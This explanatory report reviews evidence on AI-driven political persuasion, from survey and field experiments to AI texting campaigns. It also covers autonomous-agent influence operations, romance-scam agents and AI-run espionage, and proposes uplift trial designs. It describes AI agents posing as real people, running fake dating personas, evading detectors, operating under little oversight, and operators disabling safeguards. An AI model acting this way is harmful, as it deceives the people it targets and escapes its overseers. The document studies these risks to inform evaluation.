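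Advertisements can have little effect even when people are made to watch them. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) ran 59 survey experiments during the 2016 American presidential election, showing 49 campaign advertisements to 34,000 people. The average effects on how participants felt about the candidates and how they planned to vote were small, both early and late in the campaign, and among Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. By contrast, the immigration advertisement in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues raised support for in-state tuition by 13.5 percentage points. People have probably thought much less about tuition rules than about who should be president, so a new argument can change their views more. A model that scores well on obscure policies may therefore do much worse at changing votes.

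In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 existing field experiments and added nine of their own on personal contact with voters. In both sets, the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. The campaigns did get through to voters, so inattention can't fully explain the result. Party loyalty and competing messages presumably explain some of it.

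Persuasion worked in two rare situations. In the first, a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding persuadable voters. In the second, a campaign contacted people long before election day and measured the effect immediately, though this effect then faded. Most AI persuasion experiments resemble the second, since they measure opinions straight after the conversation and few take place late in a campaign.

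In the first situation, a skilled operator can add to the effect by choosing the audience. *What campaigns need to know about the difficulty of persuading*, Kalla and Broockman's summary for practitioners, describes how the canvassing group Working America ran early experiments to find out which voters its arguments moved. In one state, it used the results to choose whom to talk to, and gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than it would have by relying on polls, experience and intuition. The gain came entirely from this choice. A model test that assigns listeners at random would not measure this skill.

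An average effect of zero can also hide real effects on particular groups. *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout* cites a large field experiment on social media campaigns that had no average effect but mobilised some groups more than others. This matters because influence operations often target one group, such as voters in a single city.

### Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter

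The Internet Research Agency's campaign is the best-studied influence operation from before current AI models. For *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (2023), Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues surveyed the same 1,496 American Twitter users several times in 2016 and linked their answers to the posts in their timelines. They estimate that at least 32 million American users could have seen posts from Russian accounts in the eight months before the election.

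One per cent of users accounted for 70% of that exposure, and 10% accounted for 98%. In the last month of the election campaign, the average timeline contained about four Russian posts a day, along with 106 from national news media and 35 from American politicians. Users who called themselves strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their timelines as Democrats and independents, which means much of the Russian pro-Trump material went to people who already supported him.

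Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in people's attitudes, polarisation or votes. This is weaker evidence than a field experiment, because exposure to the Russian posts was not random. The researchers also had to count every post in a timeline as an exposure, whether or not the user read it. But the study shows how reach figures can mislead, since a campaign can claim an audience of 32 million when the typical user saw nothing from it in the final weeks and the heaviest readers already agreed with it.

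Most users saw the posts because accounts they followed had retweeted them. Better-written posts might have been retweeted more, but they would not necessarily have reached anyone who didn't already agree with them.

### Votes and petitions

Some AI experiments have tested persuasion about real elections, but they still measured its effects with surveys. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for leading candidates before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. In the American trials, a conversation of about six minutes moved support by nearly 4 points out of 100, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. The 2025 British policy experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues had an average effect of more than 9 points, which fits the idea that views on presidential candidates are harder to change than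 views on policy.

The effect was several times larger than that of typical political advertisements, but Chen and colleagues note that the advertising figures came from earlier studies with different participants. The elections were real, but the researchers recruited the voters and arranged the conversations. The result therefore shows what happens when a voter agrees to talk to a chatbot about a candidate, but it doesn't show how many voters would agree to do so.

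Changing someone's opinion may not change what they do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues had models ask British adults to sign real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. Across two experiments with 14,779 people in all, seven minutes with a model raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first and 19.7 in the second, compared with a conversation on a neutral subject.

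These effects on real behaviour are large, but they were only weakly correlated with the effects on opinion. The first experiment tested 15 conditions, combining five models with three kinds of conversation. The conditions that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18. With so few conditions, a moderate correlation is still possible, but the results don't justify assuming that the model best at changing minds is also the best at getting people to act.

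The fact-heavy instruction was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for collecting signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others collected signatures best, at 23.7 points. An evaluator who measured only opinions might therefore have tested the model with the instruction that was weakest at collecting signatures.

Opinions moved mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. An operation that wants to get supporters to act could therefore gain more from a model than you would expect from its opinion score, provided the operator knows who the supporters are.

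Hackenburg and colleagues caution that participants were paid to have the conversation and that signing a petition takes little effort. They suggest that the main obstacle to persuading people to act may be getting them to engage at all, because all eight strategies worked fairly well.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between ordinary use and a persuasion test. The field experiment assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third did the same, but then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade them.

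Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 pp. The single open conversation moved it by 21 pp.

Random assignment should have made the groups equally easy to persuade, so unusually stubborn participants can't explain the 1 pp effect. The subject may rarely have come up, or a remark in a conversation about something else may persuade less than a sustained argument. We can't tell which from the averages. If one participant in 20 had discussed the policy at length and moved by the full 21 pp, and nobody else had moved, the average would also have been about 1 pp.

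Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could easily shift its users' politics by adjusting its chatbot. That reasoning applies less well to an operator who starts the conversation, for example by posing as a friend or answering someone's post.

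Even a small effect could matter with a large enough audience. If 100 million people used the biased chatbot and it really moved them by 1 percentage point, about a million would change sides. Chen and colleagues estimated that an advertiser could persuade far fewer people, 57,000, by showing its chatbot advertisement to 130 million adults. But an effect of 1 percentage point is hard to distinguish from zero with 3,160 participants, and only someone who controls a popular chatbot could use it this way. In their 2026 benchmark, Chen and colleagues warn that malicious actors might gain control of systems that people rely on for political information.

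A covert test on Reddit suggests that AI can still persuade people outside a survey when they want to have the argument. Researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to reply to posts on r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people state an opinion and invite others to challenge it. Linch reports that the model's accounts were better at changing minds than about 98% of real users. Contractors who rated GPT-4o's arguments on similar questions for OpenAI placed the model at only about the 78th percentile.

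The two percentiles measure different things, and nobody randomly assigned posts to human and AI repliers. Some of the AI accounts also claimed false identities, including that of a trauma counsellor, which may have made them more persuasive. An ethics board would not usually allow this in a survey. Still, the people posting on the forum had asked to hear the other side, unlike the targets of most influence operations.

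### Campaigns that text voters with AI

In 2026, American campaigns began using AI on a large scale to text with voters. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes models that work from campaign-approved material and can hold thousands of conversations a day. Some are used only to find out what voters care about, and others to change their minds.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April, two organisations used such a system to support the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor. They texted more than 1.1 million voters they had identified as undecided, and just over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). That is about 0.9%, the same share as in Chen and colleagues' paid Meta advertisement. Taylor won easily, but we can't tell whether the texts affected the result.

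Other campaigns had similar response rates. Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7% of targeted voters replied and 10% to 20% of those stayed in touch with the chatbot for an hour or more, so two or three in every thousand targeted voters had a long exchange. Vector Political, which sells AI texting, told NPR that it had sent 2.5 million messages and held 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred messages (*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI*).

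Political campaigns that text voters with AI are human-AI teams. Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist, told NPR that in almost all cases a human writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when someone replies. Who enters the conversation therefore depends on the person's message, and the model's skill matters only for the 1% or 2% who answer. A test of the model alone would leave out the first message, after which most recipients drop out.

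None of these campaigns appears to have published a randomised result. The nearest benchmark is a study of ordinary text messages, which raised turnout in the 2018 midterm elections by 0.25 percentage points, according to Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. That study measured turnout rather than persuasion, and the texts did not come with a chatbot.

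Even a successful AI campaign might be hard to detect. Suppose Wisconsin's 10,000 repliers had moved as much as people in the survey experiments, with 20% changing sides. That would be 2,000 voters, or about 0.18% of everyone who received a text. To detect a difference this small reliably, researchers would need more than a million voters who got the texts and a million who didn't, and they would need to know how they all voted. A much smaller trial could work if researchers randomly gave repliers either a persuasive or a neutral chatbot, but it would not measure the effect on people who never reply.

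It is risky to infer from election results that AI persuasion doesn't work. Tadepalli notes that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, where total spending was at least $187 million. If the advertising had worked, he argues, they should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. But an election has no control group, and many other things could have moved voters. Most of that money also went on advertisements made with AI, which are much closer to ordinary campaigning than to a conversation with a model.

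Voters may also resent attempts to persuade them. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), people in Britain were less willing to take part when the outreach was meant to persuade them. The drop in the United States was slightly smaller and not statistically significant. In both countries, persuasive outreach made people feel it threatened their freedom. Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell voters in the first message that they are talking to a virtual assistant. An influence operation would ignore such rules and hide both the model and its purpose, so it might get more replies than an honest campaign using the same model.

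### What it costs to persuade one voter

Chen and colleagues' 2025 framework combines the cost of reaching someone with the chance of persuading them. They estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertising. According to Hedrih (2026) in *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?*, the top of the chatbot range is $75 in the published version.

The chatbot's estimated cost per persuaded voter depends on how the operator recruits people. It was $74 with an ordinary Meta advertisement and $53 when people were offered a dollar to talk, because so many more accepted. Recruiting on Prolific lowered it to $48, but Prolific has only about 110,000 active users in the United States, and the chatbot would persuade about 5,500 of them if they all talked to it. A month of YouTube advertising could reach 42 million viewers and, on Chen and colleagues' assumptions,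 persuade about 21,000.

Assumptions about how much of the effect survives in the field matter a great deal. In the survey, the video and the chatbot both had an effect of about 5 percentage points after five weeks. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of this would survive on YouTube. Their answers ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, for the video but 100% for the chatbot, which assumes that people who clicked on an advertisement would respond exactly like paid participants.

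Using the same costs with other discounts gives very different results:

| Share of the survey effect that survives | Video, cost per persuaded voter | Chatbot through Meta, cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $1 | $74 |
| 14% | $7 | $526 |
| 1% | $100 | $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the video's cost from the bottom row and the chatbot's from the top. Some difference in the discount is reasonable, because the $3.68 per conversation pays for someone who has typed a message, while the five cents per video view may pay for someone who isn't watching. But the chatbot would have to keep at least 74% of its survey effect to match a video that kept 1%. If the video kept the experts' median of 14%, the chatbot would have to be ten times as persuasive as it was in the survey to match it.

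Newer models make chatbots somewhat more competitive with advertisements. In the 2025 experiments, the chatbots were about as persuasive as the advertisements and raised support for in-state tuition by about 13 pp. In the later benchmark, they raised it by 20.3 pp. If the same share of the effect lasted, the cost through Meta would fall from $74 to about $47. Offering people a dollar would save almost as much, and any operator could do that without a new model.

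### The same model with two audiences

The number of people an operator persuades depends heavily on how many engage. Suppose two operators use the same model, which has an effect of 20 percentage points in a paid test, and 40% of that effect lasts a month. Each operator reaches a million people. The first texts strangers, and 1% engage. The second writes to followers built up over several years, and 10% engage. After a month, the first operator has 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.20 × 0.40 = 800 people still persuaded, and the second has 8,000. If everyone engaged, as in a paid experiment, the total would be 80,000.

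The table adds a better model and a persuader with an effect of 5 percentage points, close to what ordinary people achieved in the 2026 experiments.

| Effect in a paid test | People moved if 1% engage | People moved if 10% engage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 pp | 200 | 2,000 |
| 20 pp | 800 | 8,000 |
| 25 pp | 1,000 | 10,000 |

The improvement from 20 pp to 25 pp means 200 more people persuaded for the first operator and 2,000 more for the second. A developer who knows only the two scores can't tell which figure applies. The table also shows that a mediocre persuader with a willing audience persuades twice as many people as the best model does with an indifferent one.

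The example assumes that the people who engage are equally easy to persuade in both cases, which is unlikely. Long-standing followers probably agree with the operator already, so fewer of them can be persuaded. But they may be easier to mobilise, as the petition experiments suggest. Strangers who answer a political text might be curious and undecided, or might just want to argue.

### Which losses an operator can reduce

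In the field data on texts and advertisements, only 1% or 2% of people engage, which removes about 98% of the possible effect. The other losses are smaller. After a month, 36% to 42% of an effect remains, and after ten months about 15%. Writing posts instead of holding conversations reduces the effect by roughly a third. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly calls persuasiveness the "easy" part and attention the difficult one.

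The canvassing experiments are the main evidence against attributing nearly all of the drop from laboratory to field to inattention. Voters talked to campaign workers at length and still didn't change their votes. A model with a voter's full attention might also fail to change votes close to a general election, when people have mostly made up their minds. But on less familiar questions, the open conversation in the eight-week experiment had an effect of 21 percentage points, so getting people's attention seems to be the larger obstacle there.

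Operators can get more attention by paying for it, choosing more receptive people, reaching people through a newspaper or building up accounts over several years. These methods depend on money, patience and judgement about people. A paid experiment holds these factors fixed by giving every persuader a listener who has agreed to stay.

Models could still help get more people to engage. Convos, which supplied the system in Wisconsin, says its assistant replies within 30 seconds in any language, and Vector Political says some people talk to its agent for hours. Better opening messages or better choices of whom to contact could also bring in more people. But no published trial shows how much a newer model raises the share who engage. For an operator who gets replies from one person in a hundred, getting a second person to reply would do as much as doubling the model's effect from 20 to 40 percentage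 points, and 40 points is far above the average effect of any model in these experiments.

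## Whether automated agents are replacing the operator

Operators find receptive people, keep accounts active and choose what to send. An agent, meaning a model that uses tools to carry out a series of steps with little human direction, could also do these jobs. If agents take them over, a test in which campaign workers ask a chatbot for drafts will soon measure a way of working that operators no longer use.

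Some operators may already be handing their work to automated agents. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), a New York Times report, describes campaigns by Iran, China and groups in Israel that used freely available Chinese models. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. American officials, speaking anonymously, said it was one of the first times that agents built on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. The campaigns were crude. People also made several decisions before the first stage began, including which models to use and what to campaign for, and in most cases they decided to turn off the safeguards.

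### The swarm forecast

In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, published in *Science*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) forecast where this could lead. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, and adapt to people's responses in real time. A swarm also needs little human oversight and can work across platforms.

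They expect that one person could run thousands of personas this way. The agents would map a social network, join its communities and test different messages on their members. They would also post at irregular times and in different styles to evade detectors that look for accounts behaving alike. The main danger is a false consensus. People adjust their opinions to what others around them seem to think, so a crowd of apparently independent voices might persuade someone even if no single post would. A test with one model and one listener would miss this effect.

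The paper is an argument and contains no new experiment. Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on how platforms rank and moderate posts. They cite separate studies for many of the abilities, but they don't report a case in which a swarm changed a population's opinions. The forecast also can't show that operators are becoming unnecessary, because the paper defines a swarm as having little human oversight. A network of agents whose owner approves every post would not count as a swarm.

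Schroeder and colleagues use Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign to illustrate how cost and speed constrain operations run by people. But that campaign mostly reached users who already agreed with it. To do better, agents would have to get into communities that the Russian staff never reached, and there is little evidence for this part of the forecast.

### Agents that coordinate by themselves

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents need a manager to work together. The researchers built a small simulated social network with 10 agents as campaigners and 40 as ordinary users. Half of the users leaned towards the campaign's side. The campaigners had to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. In one version they knew only this goal, and in another they also knew which accounts were their teammates. In the third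 they held a planning session every five rounds to review their results and agree on a strategy. The researchers ran each version three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| What the campaigners had | Share of their re-shares that went to teammates | Similarity of their posts (1 = the same) | Re-shares by ordinary users, per post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 82% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Goal and list of teammates | 96% | 0.90 | 1.02 |
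| Planning sessions as well | 94% | 0.91 | 1.19 |

On several measures, giving agents a list of their teammates improved coordination about as much as the planning sessions did. This suggests that an operation could automate some of the work of supervisors who tell staff which posts to boost. The gain in reach was narrower, since ordinary users re-shared more of the campaign's posts but did not comment more often, and the audience did not become more varied.

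The campaigners' posts were also far more alike than those of ordinary users, whose similarity score was about 0.62. Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to avoid such uniformity, but here it accompanied the coordination. Agents told to vary their wording might produce less uniform posts.

The agents worked without direction only after the researchers had chosen the candidate, created the accounts and supplied the list of teammates. The audience also consisted of models. *IO Factory* (2026) also studies influence campaigns in a simulated environment populated by AI agents, so neither project shows that agents can persuade people.

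### A week of scam conversations

The best test with real listeners of an agent against human operators comes from research on romance scams. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam organisations in Southeast Asia, many of them trafficking victims. The scams have three stages: finding a target, building trust over weeks or months, and taking the money. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff worked on the first two stages, which consist mostly of scripted text conversations.

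The researchers then tested whether an agent could build trust. They told volunteers that they would chat with two people on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a university staff member with six hours of training, and the other was an agent running mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed a plan based on scammers' manuals but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

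Of the 32 volunteers who started, 22 finished. They reported significantly more trust in the agent than in the human partner, and 46% (about ten people) installed the app the agent recommended, compared with 18% (about four) for the human partner's. The agent recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle app, so some of the gap may come from the apps themselves.

The human partners were also a weaker comparison than real scammers, who have months of practice and may face violence if they miss their quotas. The volunteers had agreed to chat every day, so the experiment didn't test the stage at which most strangers would never reply. Still, the agent kept its advantage for a week, whereas Claude's lead over people in the earlier quiz experiment shrank with each question. The scam agent may have had an easier task, because it mostly listened and asked for nothing until the last day.

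The agent needed more than a model and an instruction, so the researchers built software that delayed its replies, added small typing errors, summarised each day's conversation and decided when to restart a chat that had gone quiet. A scam organisation would need someone to build this software, but only once for thousands of conversations.

Insiders said scammers had not automated further mainly because trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a model. All 34 people interviewed about AI from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for jobs such as translating messages and drafting replies. But the researchers heard of no organisation that had fully automated the trust-building stage, and senior staff always took over to get the money.

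By April 2026, at least one business had automated most of its conversations. Anthropic found that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to run more than 4,700 invented people on over 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks, these invented people exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 users. At one message a minute, human workers would need about 39,000 hours to handle that many messages, which is roughly 490 people working full time for two weeks.

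The studio still hired people, with about one real profile for every three invented ones. These workers made live video calls and followed users on social media, which helped convince them that the apps were genuine. For text messages, another model suggested three replies and the worker tapped one. Date Bait had also divided its work between a chatbot and staff.

### What hackers kept for themselves

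Hackers have handed more of their work to AI agents than propagandists have. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and broke into a handful. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work by itself. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting a system to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The review was necessary because Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work.

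This way of working had spread to criminals and lone activists by the time of Anthropic's September 2026 report. In the most automated cases, agents attacked several victims in parallel for hours or days with little supervision. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. More automation did not always mean more damage, since a person had directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

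Scammers and hackers both left the long, repetitive middle of the work to a model or junior staff, but kept control of the decisions where a mistake would do the most damage.

### Slower feedback and fragile accounts

Influence work may be harder to automate than hacking because an agent can't easily tell whether it has succeeded. A hacking agent can test whether a stolen password works. One Russian espionage group had agents check whether security software recognised its malicious programs, and then alter the programs until it no longer did. An agent could repeat that process for hours unattended. A propagandist's agent can measure views and likes, but these may have little to do with changes of opinion. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, notes that it remains uncertain whether AI-assisted foreign campaigns influence the public at all. If researchers can't settle this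 with surveys, an agent that sees only views and likes is unlikely to know whether its own campaign is working.

Even likes and clicks are slow to learn from. In the Weibo experiment with shampoo advertisements, about 0.25% of views led to a response. Suppose an agent tests a new version of a post that raises this to 0.275%, an improvement of a tenth. It would have to show each version about 670,000 times to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms might run millions of small tests, but a million such tests would need over a trillion views. If the new version doubled the response rate, just under 10,000 views of each would be enough. Agents could therefore drop bad posts quickly, but they would need a very large audience to make small improvements to good ones.

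The other obstacle is keeping accounts. A ban is a clear signal, so an agent could learn what triggers bans, much as the Russian group's agents learned what security software would catch. But a hacker loses little when an agent has to rewrite a program, while an operator who loses an established account also loses its followers. The agents in the New York Times report could open new accounts by themselves, but those accounts would start without an audience.

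*Puppets or partners?* (2026) forecasts a different solution, which it calls "cyborg propaganda", in which real people with verified accounts would post messages that a central AI system had written for them. The accounts would be harder to ban because their owners are genuine, and the owners' friends would see the posts. The model would take over the writing and coordination, and people would supply the identities. The dating apps already worked partly this way.

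### From assistant to supervisor

Reports call very different arrangements "autonomous", including agents that wait for a person to approve each post and programs that run unattended for weeks. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a paper about risks in Africa, asks researchers to define swarms by things they can observe, such as how people and agents divide the tasks. Two numbers would go a long way towards this:

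share automated = steps completed without a person / all steps

operator hours per thousand reached = 1,000 × operator hours / people reached

In these invented examples, each operation runs for a week:

| Arrangement | Share automated | Operator hours | People reached | Operator hours per thousand reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten staff write posts with a chatbot's help | 20% | 400 | 20,000 | 20 |
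| Two staff approve posts that agents write | 80% | 80 | 20,000 | 4 |
| One person sets goals; agents use new accounts | 98% | 5 | 200 | 25 |
| One person sets goals; agents use established accounts | 98% | 5 | 50,000 | 0.1 |

The operation with new accounts is almost fully automated, yet it takes more human time per thousand people reached than the office with ten staff. The last operation uses the same agents and the same five hours, but needs only 1/250 as much operator time per person reached. For a fair comparison, an investigator should also count a share of the hours someone once spent building up its accounts.

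The first number depends on what counts as a step. In the espionage example, the person's review took about 3% or 4% as long as Claude's work, if the shorter review time is paired with the shorter work time and the longer with the longer. But Anthropic put people's share of the total effort at 10% to 20%, so an investigator should also list which steps people kept. The second number makes little sense for an operation without a human audience. Schroeder and colleagues describe the pro-Russian Pravda network, whose hundreds of websites seem to exist mainly so that AI companies will collect their articles as training data.

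Even at 98%, the person who sets the goals matters for three reasons. First, the same agents could promote a candidate or a shampoo, and someone has to decide which. Second, a client or a government has to pay for the models, advertising and gig workers. Third, the person may have access that an agent can't easily get, such as a radio station, an editor's trust or a set of established accounts. When the agents run on an open model, investigators have to look for the people, the payments and the accounts on social platforms.

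The term "human-AI team" therefore covers a range of arrangements. At one end, the model is an assistant, and the operator needs to be good at writing prompts and editing drafts. At the other, the operator supervises agents, and needs to choose the right communities and notice when one of a thousand personas is about to expose the rest. Someone could be good at one job and bad at the other, so a test of how well people edit posts would be weak evidence of how well they supervise agents. The influence operations that companies have exposed fall at many points along this range. The Central African radio station used Claude much like an office assistant, while the Bangladeshi operator's program could schedule videos a month ahead.

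When a person only supervises an agent, testing the model alone is almost the same as testing the person and model together. A researcher who gives an agent a goal, lets it run and reads the results does most of what a supervisor does, but lacks the supervisor's accounts, money and knowledge of the audience.

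## What an evaluation of teams would have to measure

No published trial appears to have given the same influence campaign to both supervised and unattended models, so nobody knows how closely their results would match. Researchers could take much of the design for such a trial from biology, where studies have already tested whether models help novices with dangerous laboratory work.

### Four groups and two levels of skill

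Every operator would get the same brief, such as winning support for a little-known local policy, and one working day to write posts, plan whom to target and hold some live conversations. The trial would compare four groups:

- people alone, with a search engine and other ordinary tools but no language model
- people with those tools and the best open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers
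- people with those tools and the new model
- the new model alone, following an instruction that someone wrote in advance

Half of the operators would be novices and half communications professionals. Within each half, the researchers would randomly assign each person to one of the three groups that have operators. The results below are invented, and all figures are persuasion effects in percentage points.

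| | Novices | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 2 | 5 |
| People with the open-weight model | 5 | 6 |
| People with the new model | 5.5 | 8 |
| New model alone | 6 | 6 |
| Uplift | +3.5 | +3 |
| Gain from the release | +0.5 | +2 |
| Synergy | −0.5 | +2 |

As before, uplift compares the team with people alone, and synergy compares it with people or the model alone, whichever does better, which is the model in both columns. The gain from the release compares the team with people using the open-weight model, which operators would have anyway, so this measure matters most to a developer deciding whether to release. In the example, novices get slightly more uplift than professionals, but they could already get most of it from the open-weight model. The release helps professionals four times as much as it helps novices.

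Measuring only the gain from each release could miss a large cumulative increase. Suppose every new model adds 1 percentage point to what operators can do with the best open model, and open models then catch up before the next release. No release would look worse than 1 point, but after five releases operators would be 5 points more persuasive. One of the 16 people with experience of running uplift studies interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) called this a "boiling frog" problem. Comparing operators with the group working without any model guards against it, although this group becomes more artificial as AI spreads into ordinary tools. Search engines now show AI summaries, for example, which the researchers would have to block.

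The model-alone group needs as much care as the others. Changing the instruction nearly halved GPT-5's effect in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, so several people should each write an instruction. Calculating synergy means comparing the team with the better of two results, people alone and the model alone. When the two are about equally good, chance has usually inflated the better result, so the team looks slightly worse than it is. Large groups keep this error small.

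The researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. If they do, a team could show no gain from using the model only because it refused to help. An operator who got around the refusals might then gain much more than the trial measured. If the developer can supply a version without safeguards, testing both versions would show how much the model can help and how much the safeguards reduce that help.

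### What trials of dangerous biology found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether models help novices in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks for five tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged their samples didn't know who had used a model.

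Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The trial could easily have missed an uplift from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. With so few successes, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The group with models did better on more detailed measures, including 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Combining all five tasks, the researchers estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. A persuasion trial that counted only changed votes could miss similar differences. It should also record intermediate results, such as usable drafts and sound targeting plans, and a pilot should first establish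 what people can do without a model.

Models of the same generation had done extremely well by themselves. *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), an essay published by the AI evaluation group METR and written by someone who helped run the trial, reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. Anyone who judged the risk from that score would have expected much more uplift than the novices showed. This is good evidence for testing people and models together, but the gap may be smaller for influence operations, where a model can write a post that is ready to publish, than for lab work, which a person has to carry out.

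*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists ten earlier studies of whether models help people with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Most found little or no reliable uplift, and many had fewer than 30 participants. The largest gain came from a study of biology tasks done on a computer, in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them. Influence work is more like those computer tasks than like laboratory work.

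### Creating a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, then ran a larger study of their own before the release of a new model. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training to write attack plans for invented scenarios. One group used the model, and another used only a search engine. A third group used a search engine on the first day and revised their plans with the model on the second. Experts then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced. Staff had removed phrases that would have revealed this, such as "the LLM told me".

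This design separates help with creating a plan from help with improving one. For at least one of the four weapon types, the model made people significantly better at one of these tasks and significantly worse at the other. Operators also do both kinds of work. The Kenyan operator asked Claude for whole batches of posts, while the Russian state journalists mostly used it as a sub-editor.

No group in the revision test revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement on the second day may have come from the extra time. A persuasion trial should include operators who revise their drafts unaided for the same number of hours.

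Gupta and colleagues decided in advance that uplift would count as material only if the improvement was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring range, for both new and revised plans. Of the four weapon types, only the radiological plans met this standard. But when experts judged the quality of instruction in the model-assisted plans without comparing them with the others, all four types passed the threshold for expert-level help. After Amazon added safeguards and repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

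Persuasion trials shouldn't copy this design's exclusion of skilled people. Gupta and colleagues excluded them because they could already plan an attack without a model, so a release would not newly enable them. In influence operations, however, skilled people already do much of the harm, and a large part of the worry is that a model would let them do more. A trial limited to novices would not measure that increase.

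### Seven outcomes

Operators want several things from a model, and no single score would cover them all. The measures below would also quantify the speed, scale and depth of influence operations, which Anthropic has so far mostly described in words.

| Outcome | A safe way to measure it | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion effect | Consenting participants read the posts or chat with the persuader, then rate the policy | Whether anyone would pay attention unpaid |
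| Usable output per hour | Reviewers who don't know the group count the posts fit to publish | Whether extra posts would find readers |
| Cost per person moved | Add up wages, model and audience costs, then divide by people moved | The cost of keeping fake accounts alive |
| Language and cultural fit | Local readers try to pick out the operators' posts from genuine ones | Slips that appear only over months |
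| Quality of targeting plans | Check the chosen groups against the results of a past experiment | Private data that a real operator may hold |
| Likelihood of detection | Trained moderators search a closed test platform for the operators' accounts | Technical signals that only platforms see |
| Persistence | Ask the same participants again after one month and after several | People who don't answer the second time |

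Half of the operators could argue for the policy and half against it, to avoid pushing the audience towards one side. The researchers would check the claims in posts before anyone read them and explain the posts' purpose afterwards. They could not check live conversations in advance, so they would need to correct any false claims with the participants afterwards. Because of these precautions, a team that wanted to lie would do worse in the trial than outside it.

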